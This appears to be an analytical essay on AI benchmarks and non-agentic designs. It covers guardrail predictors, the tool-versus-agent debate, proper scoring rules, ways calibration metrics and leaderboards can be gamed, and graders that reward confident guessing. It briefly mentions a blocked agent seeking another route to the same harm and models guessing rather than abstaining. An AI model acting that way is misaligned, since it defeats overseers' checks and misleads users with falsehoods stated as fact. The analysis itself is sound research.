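The guardrail that LawZero proposes uses a predictor to stop an agent's actions instead of selecting them. How high the estimated probability of harm must be before it blocks a command depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that wrongly blocking a harmless command wastes one hour and that allowing a harmful one costs 99 hours of repairs. If blocking a harmful command costs nothing, the program should block whenever

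p × 99 > (1 − p) × 1

where p is the probability of harm. This works out to any p above 1%. Here the size of the estimate matters as well as the ranking. A predictor that gave 0.5% to commands whose true risk was 5% would let them all through, even if it ranked every command correctly.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 20 are harmful. The guardrail stops 18 of those and wrongly blocks 30 harmless ones. Without it, the 20 harmful commands would waste 99 hours each, or 1,980 hours in total. With it, the two missed commands waste 198 hours and the false alarms waste 30, for a total of 228, so the guardrail saves 1,752 hours. But if the harms don't affect the files that the grader inspects, the guardrail would change the agent's benchmark score only through the tasks that the false alarms prevented the agent from finishing.

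A benchmark could measure this value in two ways. The first is to give the predictor a fixed record of proposed actions with known consequences and score its estimates. A non-agentic system could take this test directly, and every entrant would face the same cases. The second is to run an agent on the same tasks with and without the guardrail, and report completed tasks, harms and false alarms separately. This is more expensive but also shows how the agent responds to being blocked, such as by asking for permission, giving up or looking for another route to the same harm. Serious harms are rare in ordinary work, so either test would need many deliberately risky cases, and its results would depend on how well those cases resembled real ones.

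### Which disadvantages the evidence supports

Any system that can't take actions, such as a predictor, can't compete on OSWorld or in METR's tests, and no change to the predictor itself would fix this. On SWE-bench, the barrier is mostly the submission format, since a generator and a short program are enough to turn a predictor's estimates into a submission.

The evidence that non-agentic systems score low on agent benchmarks is more about harnesses than models. Fixed pipelines kept up with agents in 2024 and had fallen behind by mid-2025, perhaps partly because developers were training models to work in loops. Nobody has yet shown how a capable model without goals would score in either kind of harness, so the strongest version of premise 3 is still untested.

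SWE-bench provides good evidence that non-agentic systems go unrecognized, since selectors and pipelines have contributed to scores that readers credit to agents or to the models inside them. Non-agentic systems can also be useful in ways that agent benchmarks don't score, because the grading rules ignore well-judged confidence and most prevented harm. How useful this is in practice depends partly on whether customers want it.

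## Whether benchmarks or economic demand drive the move to agents

Premise 4 is that non-agentic designs fall behind because of what benchmarks measure, not because they are less useful or less in demand. The rival explanation is that labs build agents because agents are worth more money, and would have built them even without leaderboards. People made this argument years before SWE-bench.

### Why tools might lose to agents

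In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work as a tool, like Google Maps. Such a tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky expected tools to be extremely useful and much safer than agents.

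The best-known reply is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which was online by 2017. Branwen's economic argument is that a person who approves every action becomes a bottleneck. Suppose a model takes 60 minutes to draft a piece of work and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Removing the person saves 14% of the total time. If a later model needs only 6 minutes, removing the person saves 63%. The incentive to drop the check therefore grows as models improve, even if some extra mistakes get through.

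Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, where if human oversight accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the trading speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own errors, including misclicks. Branwen adds that customers want outcomes, so a driver would rather be at the destination than have excellent directions to it.

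The essay's other argument is that acting makes a system better at learning. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. It would need around 2,000 tests if it chose temperatures at random, but only 10 if it used each result to halve the remaining range. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo started by predicting human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself.

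Branwen also offers a proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, so the best agent can match the best tool and may beat it. However, the proof compares the best possible systems and doesn't account for the effort of supervising an agent that takes harmful actions it could have avoided.

### What defenders of non-agentic designs reply

Language models fit the learning argument less well than AlphaGo does. They got most of their general knowledge from pretraining on a fixed body of text, before any reinforcement learning. A defender of tools can accept that agents are useful and still hold that most of their intelligence comes from learning to predict text.

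Bengio and colleagues reply more directly that choosing informative experiments doesn't require an agent trained by reinforcement learning, because probabilities are enough. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Experiment A would give a positive result 90% of the time if the first theory is true and 10% of the time if the second is. Experiment B would give a positive result half the time either way. A scientist who gets these four probabilities from a predictor can see that A would help distinguish the theories and B wouldn't, and can choose to run A.

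This is a good answer to the claim that a system needs goals to learn efficiently, but a weaker one to the claim that acting helps. Someone still has to run the experiment, and if a program did that, the whole system would become an agent.

Bengio and colleagues concede much of the economic argument. To explain why companies and countries are racing to build agents, they cite profit, military competition and wishful thinking among developers, but not benchmarks. They think competition selects for more autonomous systems even when everyone would be safer without them. They propose international coordination, which they hope will be easier to achieve if safer designs can supply many of the same benefits.

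In their view, the demand for agents is real but a poor guide to what society should build. Anthropic's own filing to go public lends this some support. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, the company warns that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with autonomous systems, that the law is unclear on when an agent's actions bind the customer using it, and that a severe enough incident could exceed what insurers can cover. If customers had to pay for those risks in advance, they might buy fewer agents or spend more on checking them.

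### The order of events

If benchmarks caused the move to agents, they should have come first. The table gives the main dates for coding, where both the benchmarks and the products are most developed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | GitHub starts selling Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types |
| March 2023 | A developer releases Auto-GPT, which runs GPT-4 in a loop toward a goal the user sets |
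| October 2023 | Jimenez and colleagues release SWE-bench |
| March 2024 | The startup Cognition announces Devin, a coding agent, and advertises its SWE-bench score |
| August 2024 | OpenAI releases SWE-bench Verified |
| October 2024 | Anthropic puts SWE-bench Verified in its main table for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent |

Large revenue came later. The investment site InterCapital puts Claude Code's annualized revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026. More recent figures cover all of Anthropic's products. Franzen reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, up 45% in three months, and considers that growth a slowdown.

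The filing also allows a rough comparison of spending with and without the coding agent. Users of Claude's enterprise plan who don't use Claude Code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo's (2026) *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. The top 5% of Claude Code users on that plan spend about 20 times as much, according to a Chinese-language analysis of the filing, 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*. This compares the heaviest Claude Code users with the average non-user, so the typical gap must be smaller.

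Revenue is also an imperfect measure of how much customers benefit. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based charges. An agent that spends an hour reading files and rerunning tests uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, so it brings in more money even if the customer values both equally. A predictor that returned a single probability would earn very little under this pricing, unless the seller charged much more for each answer. Some customers also doubt that AI is worth what they pay for it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 40% of nearly 1,000 companies reported that AI had cut costs by less than 10%.

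Revenue from coding agents came too late to have led people to build SWE-bench, but the expectation of revenue could have. Programmers were already paying for Copilot, and a laboratory that hoped to sell an agent in 2025 had to start work well before then. People were also building general-purpose agents such as Auto-GPT before SWE-bench existed.

Satish Chandra, a software engineer at Google, gives the benchmark more credit, writing in CACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* that SWE-bench "has essentially spurred the move towards agentic techniques". Chandra works on AI products for programmers and is well placed to see such an effect, but offers no evidence about what developers would have done without the benchmark. The early success of Agentless also complicates the claim, because a laboratory that cared only about the score had little reason to abandon fixed pipelines in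 mid-2024. Laboratories later trained models for agent loops anyway, which suggests they had other reasons, such as products that would have to handle tasks nobody could plan in advance.

Laboratories may build agents partly because they use them themselves. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A laboratory with that plan would want coding agents even if nobody outside the company bought them.

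### Benchmarks compared with the work people do

Another way to test the demand explanation is to check whether benchmarks cover the work that employers pay most for. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks. They used a language model to match each task to the occupations and skills in O*NET, a US government database of what workers do. Two people checked 90 of the tasks, and agreement was around 90%.

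The tasks were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which makes up 7.6% of US employment by the study's count. Most tasks in this category were programming. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although people do 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks on computers. According to the newsletter summary *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, US employers pay managers about $1.33 trillion a year, more than twice the $564 billion they pay computer and mathematical workers.

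Wang and colleagues conclude that "methodological convenience" explains the pattern better than economic value does. Researchers build benchmarks where they can state a task clearly and check the answer automatically. If this is right, demand alone would have produced a different set of benchmarks, which supports premise 4.

But total pay is a poor measure of the demand for agents, because a laboratory can earn money only from work an agent does well enough to sell. Suppose agents could take over 5% of computing work but only 0.1% of management. The computing work would be worth $28 billion a year in wages and the management work $1.3 billion, so a laboratory that cared only about money would still choose programming. These percentages are invented, and the study has no measured ones.

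Programming also has both automatic checking and paying customers. The same tests that make a benchmark cheap to run let a laboratory train a model on thousands of tasks and let a buyer find out within minutes whether the code works, whereas a mistake in a contract might not surface for years. Convenient grading and commercial demand would therefore produce much the same concentration on programming, and the study can't separate their effects. The newsletter's editors add that agents may develop in software first and then spread to other kinds of work.

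The study also measures the supply of benchmarks, not the effort laboratories put into each one. Wang and colleagues took no more than about 300 tasks from most of the benchmarks, so an obscure benchmark can count as much as SWE-bench.

Comparing tasks within programming would be more informative, since the customers and the code would be the same. Chandra points out that no widely adopted benchmarks exist for reviewing code, debugging it or converting it from one form to another. Code review is especially relevant because its output is a judgment, which a non-agentic system could supply directly. If companies pay well for code review but progress on it lags behind progress on bug fixing, demand alone can't explain the move to agents. Chandra calls the lack of benchmarks a missed opportunity for developers but doesn't compare progress on code review and bug fixing.

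Some newer benchmarks are designed around economic value. GDPval, the test of office work, covers more kinds of work than any of the other 42 benchmarks in the study. *JobBench* (2026) describes GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on whole freelance projects, as "scoped primarily by economic values". In these cases, demand came before the benchmarks and influenced them. Both benchmarks grade finished work, so a system that only warned people about likely mistakes would get no credit on either.

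### Three causal accounts

One explanation for laboratories' move to agents is that agent benchmarks changed what they could publish, advertise and train on. Another is that customers would pay for agents, and benchmarks only measured the results. A third combines the two, with demand setting the direction and benchmarks influencing the speed and the choice of tasks. In that case, customers' need for software would explain why laboratories build coding agents at all, and SWE-bench would explain why they have put more work into fixing Python bugs than into reviewing code.

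Benchmarks and economic demand are hard to separate as causes because a high score helps sell a product, which in turn gives the laboratory a reason to raise the score. Investors' reasoning involves both. PitchBook (2026) calls Claude Code Anthropic's lasting advantage, rather than the company's lead of 10.6 percentage points over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, but cites that lead in the same passage.

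Better evidence would come from cases where demand and benchmarks point in different directions.

| Observation | Benchmark-led | Demand-led | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prominent benchmark appears for a task nobody pays for | Large, lasting effort | Little effort | Some effort, which fades |
| A benchmark appears for a task that already has paying customers | Effort jumps | Effort continues as before | Effort speeds up and shifts toward what the benchmark scores |
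| A task has paying customers but no benchmark | Little effort | Effort in line with spending | Effort, but slower progress |

ARC-AGI-3 is close to a case where the benchmark alone drives the work, since nobody buys solutions to its games. OpenAI achieved a perfect score within eight months of the benchmark's release. This is some evidence that a benchmark can attract effort without commercial demand, although most of the improvement may have come from training models for other work.

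When OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, so the change doesn't show what laboratories would do without a public coding score. Losing a public benchmark wouldn't necessarily leave them without a target, because they can also measure what they care about privately, as they do with prediction loss.

The existing evidence best fits an account in which both benchmarks and economic demand drive the move to agents. Interest in agents came before SWE-bench, and the revenue is too large to dismiss as an effect of leaderboards. But the choice of tasks follows ease of grading more closely than total pay. For premise 4, this means low demand probably does explain part of the shortfall in non-agentic work. The premise is more convincing for tasks such as code review and guardrails, where a predictor might be valuable but no prominent benchmark would show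 it.

### How an early lead could grow

Present demand may also result partly from past investment. In this version of the combined account, early investment makes agents better, better agents attract more customers, and the customers' money pays for further improvement.

In a simple model, a small early push toward agents grows only if customers respond strongly to differences in quality. Suppose agents and predictors start out equally promising, and the quality of each design equals the total investment it has received. In the first year, publicity from a benchmark gives agents 60% of the investment. After that, each design's share of new investment is proportional to the square of its quality, because customers strongly prefer the better product. The agents' share rises to 69% in the second year, 77% in the third and 83% in the fourth. If the shares were proportional to quality itself,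 agents would stay at 60%.

The way agents overtook fixed pipelines at bug fixing is consistent with such a process. But the same thing would have happened if, as Branwen's argument implies, agents had always had more room to improve.

Temporary funding for non-agentic designs could help distinguish between these possibilities. If funders paid for several years of work on predictors and customers kept buying them after the money ended, the earlier lack of demand would have been partly a result of underinvestment. If customers returned to agents once the funding stopped, Branwen's explanation would look stronger. The money that Canada and Germany awarded LawZero could become a small test, provided LawZero turns its Predictor into a product customers can buy and compare with the agents already on sale.

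## Proper scoring rules and calibration

Premise 5 requires a benchmark on which a system can do well just by predicting. Such a system outputs probabilities, so the benchmark needs a scoring rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. Under a badly chosen rule, a system can score better by reporting a probability that differs from its actual estimate.

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to analyze the weather. Brier proposed a score that would remove the temptation.

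### Why honest reports get the best expected score

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (q − x)², where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Brier's original version added the squared errors for both outcomes, so it ranged from 0 to 2 and was twice the score defined here.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and reports q. The expected score is

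p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Its derivative with respect to q is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(q − p). This is negative when q is below p, zero when they are equal and positive when q is above p, so the expected score is lowest when the report equals the belief. The same expression can also be written as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part comes from the randomness of the event, and no report can reduce it. The second part is the penalty for reporting a probability other than p.

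A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score, as with the Brier score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the general idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Good also proposed the log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and is also strictly proper.

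The table shows the expected scores of a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%.

| Report | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |

Absolute error, the distance between q and x, is an improper scoring rule. Its expected value is p + (1 − 2p)q, which is linear in q, so reporting 0 or 1 always minimizes it. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70%, or even 51%, therefore minimizes expected error by reporting 100%.

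Ordinary accuracy, which measures how often the outcome the forecaster rated more likely happened, is proper but not strictly proper. Reporting an honest probability never lowers the forecaster's expected score, but a forecaster who believes 51% can report 99% and get the same score.

Gneiting and Raftery also give a rigorous version of Leonard Savage's 1971 result on how to construct proper rules. The construction is easier to follow with the sign flipped, so that higher scores are better. It starts with any curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends upward everywhere, like a bowl. The score for a report of q comes from the straight line that touches the curve at q. The forecaster gets the line's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't.

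Because the line is straight, a forecaster with belief p expects a score equal to the line's height at p. A bowl-shaped curve lies above every such line except at the point where they touch, so the line for an honest report, which touches the curve at p, is the highest one there. The Brier score comes from the curve p² − p. At 0.7, the curve's height is −0.21, while the lines for reports of 50% and 100% are at −0.25 and −0.30. These are the figures in the table with the sign reversed.

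### Brier and log scores on a confident mistake

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, one for each such curve, and they differ in how much they penalize each kind of error.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

Raising a wrong forecast from 99% to 99.9% barely changes its Brier score but adds 2.3 to its log score. Under the log score, one wrong forecast of 100% makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts were. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, defends this by comparing the forecaster to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and has nothing left to bet.

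The difference between the Brier score and the log score matters for guardrails, which have to estimate small risks. Suppose a predictor assigns a 0.5% risk of harm to commands whose true risk is 5%. This error raises its expected Brier score by 0.002, the same amount as predicting 54.5% when the true risk is 50%. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the first error is about 17 times as large as for the second. A guardrail benchmark that used only the Brier score could therefore make a dangerous error look negligible.

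With more than two outcomes, the Brier and log scores can rank two forecasts of the same event differently. In MacKay's example, Brazil beats Ghana at football. One forecaster gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The first has the better Brier score, even though the second gave the win a higher probability, because the Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other outcomes. The log score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, so it favors the second. It is also the basis of log-perplexity, a measure of how well language models predict text.

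### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A single average doesn't show why a forecaster did badly. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that do. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that group k has n_k forecasts of q_k, and let f_k be the share of those events that happened. With N forecasts in all, and f the share of all the events that happened,

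Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = the sum of n_k(q_k − f_k)², divided by N
- resolution = the sum of n_k(f_k − f)², divided by N
- uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Reliability measures calibration errors, so a lower value is better, despite its name. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated events that happened from events that didn't. Uncertainty depends only on the events. The split into these three terms is exact when all the forecasts in a group are identical.

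Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days, and three forecasters each give a chance of rain every day. The first always says 50%. The second and third each say 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest. It rains at those rates for the second forecaster. The third is overconfident, because it rains on 80% of the days they gave 90% and on 20% of the days they gave 10%.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
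|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Calibrated 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Overconfident 90% and 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The overconfident forecaster is less well calibrated but much more useful, so ranking the two by calibration alone would put the less useful one first. Brier noted in 1950 that how well stated and observed frequencies match is not enough to show how useful forecasts are.

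Calibration is also easier to repair than resolution. Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. Relabeling the overconfident forecaster's 90% forecasts as 80% and 10% forecasts as 20% improves the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. No relabeling could bring it to 0.09, because that would require knowing more about which days will be wet.

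### Expected calibration error and how to game it

Machine learning researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and take the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to each of 100 events and 80% to each of another 100, and 70 events in each group happen. If the two groups fall into separate bins, each bin has a gap of ten percentage points and ECE is 0.10. If one bin covers everything from 50% to 100%, the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 70%, so ECE is zero.

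Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If every prediction has its own bin, the observed frequency in each is either 0 or 1, and even perfect probabilities look badly wrong. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between one-third and two-thirds. A forecaster who knows and reports all of them gets an ECE of at least 0.33. One who says 50% every time uses only one bin, and with 100 events would typically get about 0.04. Hartline and colleagues show that on the other calibration measures then known, replacing every forecast with the average forecast also never makes the measured error worse, and often makes it better.

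The choice of bins can also change which model looks best. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared image classifiers with the same architecture, trained on different subsets of the data. Under the standard measure, the relationship between calibration and predictive quality reversed when the number of bins was cut from 2,000 to five. A developer who can choose the number of bins can therefore influence the result.

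Hartline and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both propose measures that honest reporting minimizes. Hartline and colleagues' measure splits the forecasts into those below a cutoff and those above it. In each group, it squares the difference between the sum of the stated probabilities and the number of events that happened. It adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the result over all possible cutoffs. Chance adds the same expected amount whatever the forecaster reports, so misreporting can only increase the expected error. Lu and colleagues' squared measures also gave more stable rankings when the number of bins changed.

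These guarantees assume that forecasters can't adjust later forecasts after seeing earlier outcomes. Suppose a forecaster honestly says 50% on 100 days and it rains on 55 of them. If the forecaster knows that the next ten days will be dry, saying 50% on each brings the record to 55 wet days out of 110, which is perfect calibration. Under the Brier score, each of those ten false reports would add a penalty of 0.25. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that when forecasts come in sequence, no measure can make honesty exactly optimal and also reliably tell calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones, although approximate solutions exist.

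A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated if half of the events happen, so even a calibration measure that can't be gamed would have to give them a near-perfect result. Calibration is therefore more useful as a diagnostic alongside a proper score than as a way to rank forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends computing at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration.

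### Why a leaderboard can reward exaggeration

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. A leaderboard entrant may care only about coming first, which is a different goal from maximizing expected score.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters predict one event. The first believes its probability is 80%, and the second believes it is 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% instead, their expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to about 0.18, but their chance of winning rises to 80%.

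Honest forecasting can make it impossible to win a competition. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses even though her forecast is exactly right.

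Andrew Landgraf exploited this to win a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, in which entrants submitted probabilities for college basketball games. Landgraf told Kaggle afterward that the winning method had modeled both the games and the other competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. A developer could do the same on an AI leaderboard by adjusting a model's probabilities before submitting them.

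Adding questions doesn't always restore honesty. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a strong leader can improve their chance of winning by being too cautious. Suppose an expert knows that each event has either a 90% or a 10% chance, while all the rivals say 50%. An expert who reports these probabilities beats the rivals whenever more than 70% of events go the likelier way. Reporting 70% and 30% instead lowers that threshold to 60%. The expert is already very likely to win a long contest, so the gain is tiny, but the published probabilities are now off by 20 percentage points. The paper also finds that two contestants stay roughly honest if each has a chance of winning and is unsure enough about what the other will report.

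Any prize for passing a threshold rewards gambling. MacKay notes that, for this reason, a weather forecaster's bonus must be proportional to the score. A developer that gets publicity only for setting a record has a similar incentive to gamble.

### Contests designed for honest forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic winner can always make honesty strictly best. Their alternative is a lottery. Each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the chance then changes according to how the forecaster did compared with everyone else:

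chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The score here is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if they report honestly and 49.4% if they say 95%. Exaggeration no longer helps, because the chance of winning rises and falls in proportion to a proper score.

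The weakness is that, with these numbers, the prize is almost a coin toss. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows.

With many contestants, this can take a very large number of questions. Frongillo and colleagues show that the number needed to find a nearly optimal forecaster grows slightly faster than the number of contestants. Their own method also chooses the winner at random, but with chances that depend smoothly on total scores, and it needs far fewer questions. Going from 100 to 10,000 contestants multiplies the number of questions by about 200 under the separate lotteries and only by two under their method. However, their method no longer guarantees exact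 honesty, only that sensible contestants will report something close to their beliefs.

A public leaderboard could publish average scores with margins of error and treat close entries as tied. This would be simpler than drawing the winner by lot, which would probably be unpopular. Treating close entries as tied wouldn't remove the incentive to come first, but it would make a narrow lead worth less.

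### Missing questions, unequal difficulty and luck

Entrants can improve an average Brier score by answering only easy questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that a forecaster whose average is p(1 − p) should skip every question with a probability between p and 1 − p, even when the forecaster knows that probability exactly. For example, someone with an average of 0.09, which is 0.1 × 0.9, should skip an event known to have a 30% chance, because an honest answer has a worse expected score of 0.21.

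The simplest remedy is to require an answer to every question. Another is to fill in a forecast or score for each unanswered question. The tournament described in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) assigned equal probabilities to all outcomes when a competing system left a question unanswered. On a yes-or-no question, this gives a penalty of 0.25, and an honest answer never has a worse expected score. For people who joined a question late, the organizers filled in the median score of the other forecasters. Someone who knew less than the crowd could therefore gain by waiting.

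Questions also differ in difficulty. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for events that happen half the time but only 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% on all the other questions averages about 0.125. One who gives the base rate on the rare events but improves the score on the other questions to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. A test that mixes rare disasters with close elections would therefore mostly measure skill at predicting elections.

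A benchmark can adjust scores for question difficulty, though no adjustment fully replaces giving every entrant the same questions. One way is to subtract the crowd's score on the same question, as *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) does. The scoring rule stays proper if a forecaster's own report can't affect the crowd's score. ForecastBench, a forecasting leaderboard, instead uses an index adjusted for each question's estimated difficulty, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes. Dividing by a reference score is riskier because, as Gneiting and Raftery warn, the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper. Murphy showed, however, that with the Brier score the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

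Luck remains a problem even when all forecasters are honest and answer every question. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) considers 100 events that each have a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a total Brier score of exactly 25. A worse forecaster who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of 0.98. This gives the worse forecaster about a 15% chance of beating the perfect one. With ten such forecasters, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is about 80%. With 27, the number of private versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, it is almost 99%.

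Aldous also simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions of varying probability. The contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won. The most accurate contestants made nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate contestants happened to err in the right direction and scored better. When even the best contestants had typical errors of 15 points, the more accurate ones were more likely to win. The simulation assumes that contestants' errors are independent, which Aldous considers unrealistic because people working from the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. AI models trained on similar text probably do too, so the effect on a real leaderboard may be smaller.

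Adding questions helps, but slowly. In the example with 50% events, quadrupling the questions to 400 would cut the worse forecaster's chance of beating the perfect one from about 15% to 2%. Limiting how many versions each developer can enter would also help, since every extra entry is another chance to win by luck.

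## Grading confidence and abstention on question-answering leaderboards

Most question-answering benchmarks don't require the model to give a probability with its answer. The grader only marks the answer right or wrong. A model can abstain instead of guessing, but an abstention scores zero, the same as a wrong guess.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of grading is a large part of why models still state falsehoods confidently. If a model has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing someone's birthday, a guess earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The best policy is therefore to always answer, just as the best policy on SWE-bench is to submit even doubtful patches.

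The paper traces the falsehoods to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will invent answers for at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but this would lower its score on most benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

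OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and almost never abstained, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined to answer the other 52%.

The argument proves which test-taking strategy is best, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from benchmarks. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Benchmarks would have to act through training, where experiments can test the effect. A later version of the paper, in *Nature*, has the blunter title *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, according to a Georgia Tech announcement with the same title.

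### Stating the required confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in the question itself, how confident it should be before answering. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

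At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, which is a slip.)

| Confidence | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | Answer |

Ordinary grading is the case t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Some human exams have long used similar penalties for wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

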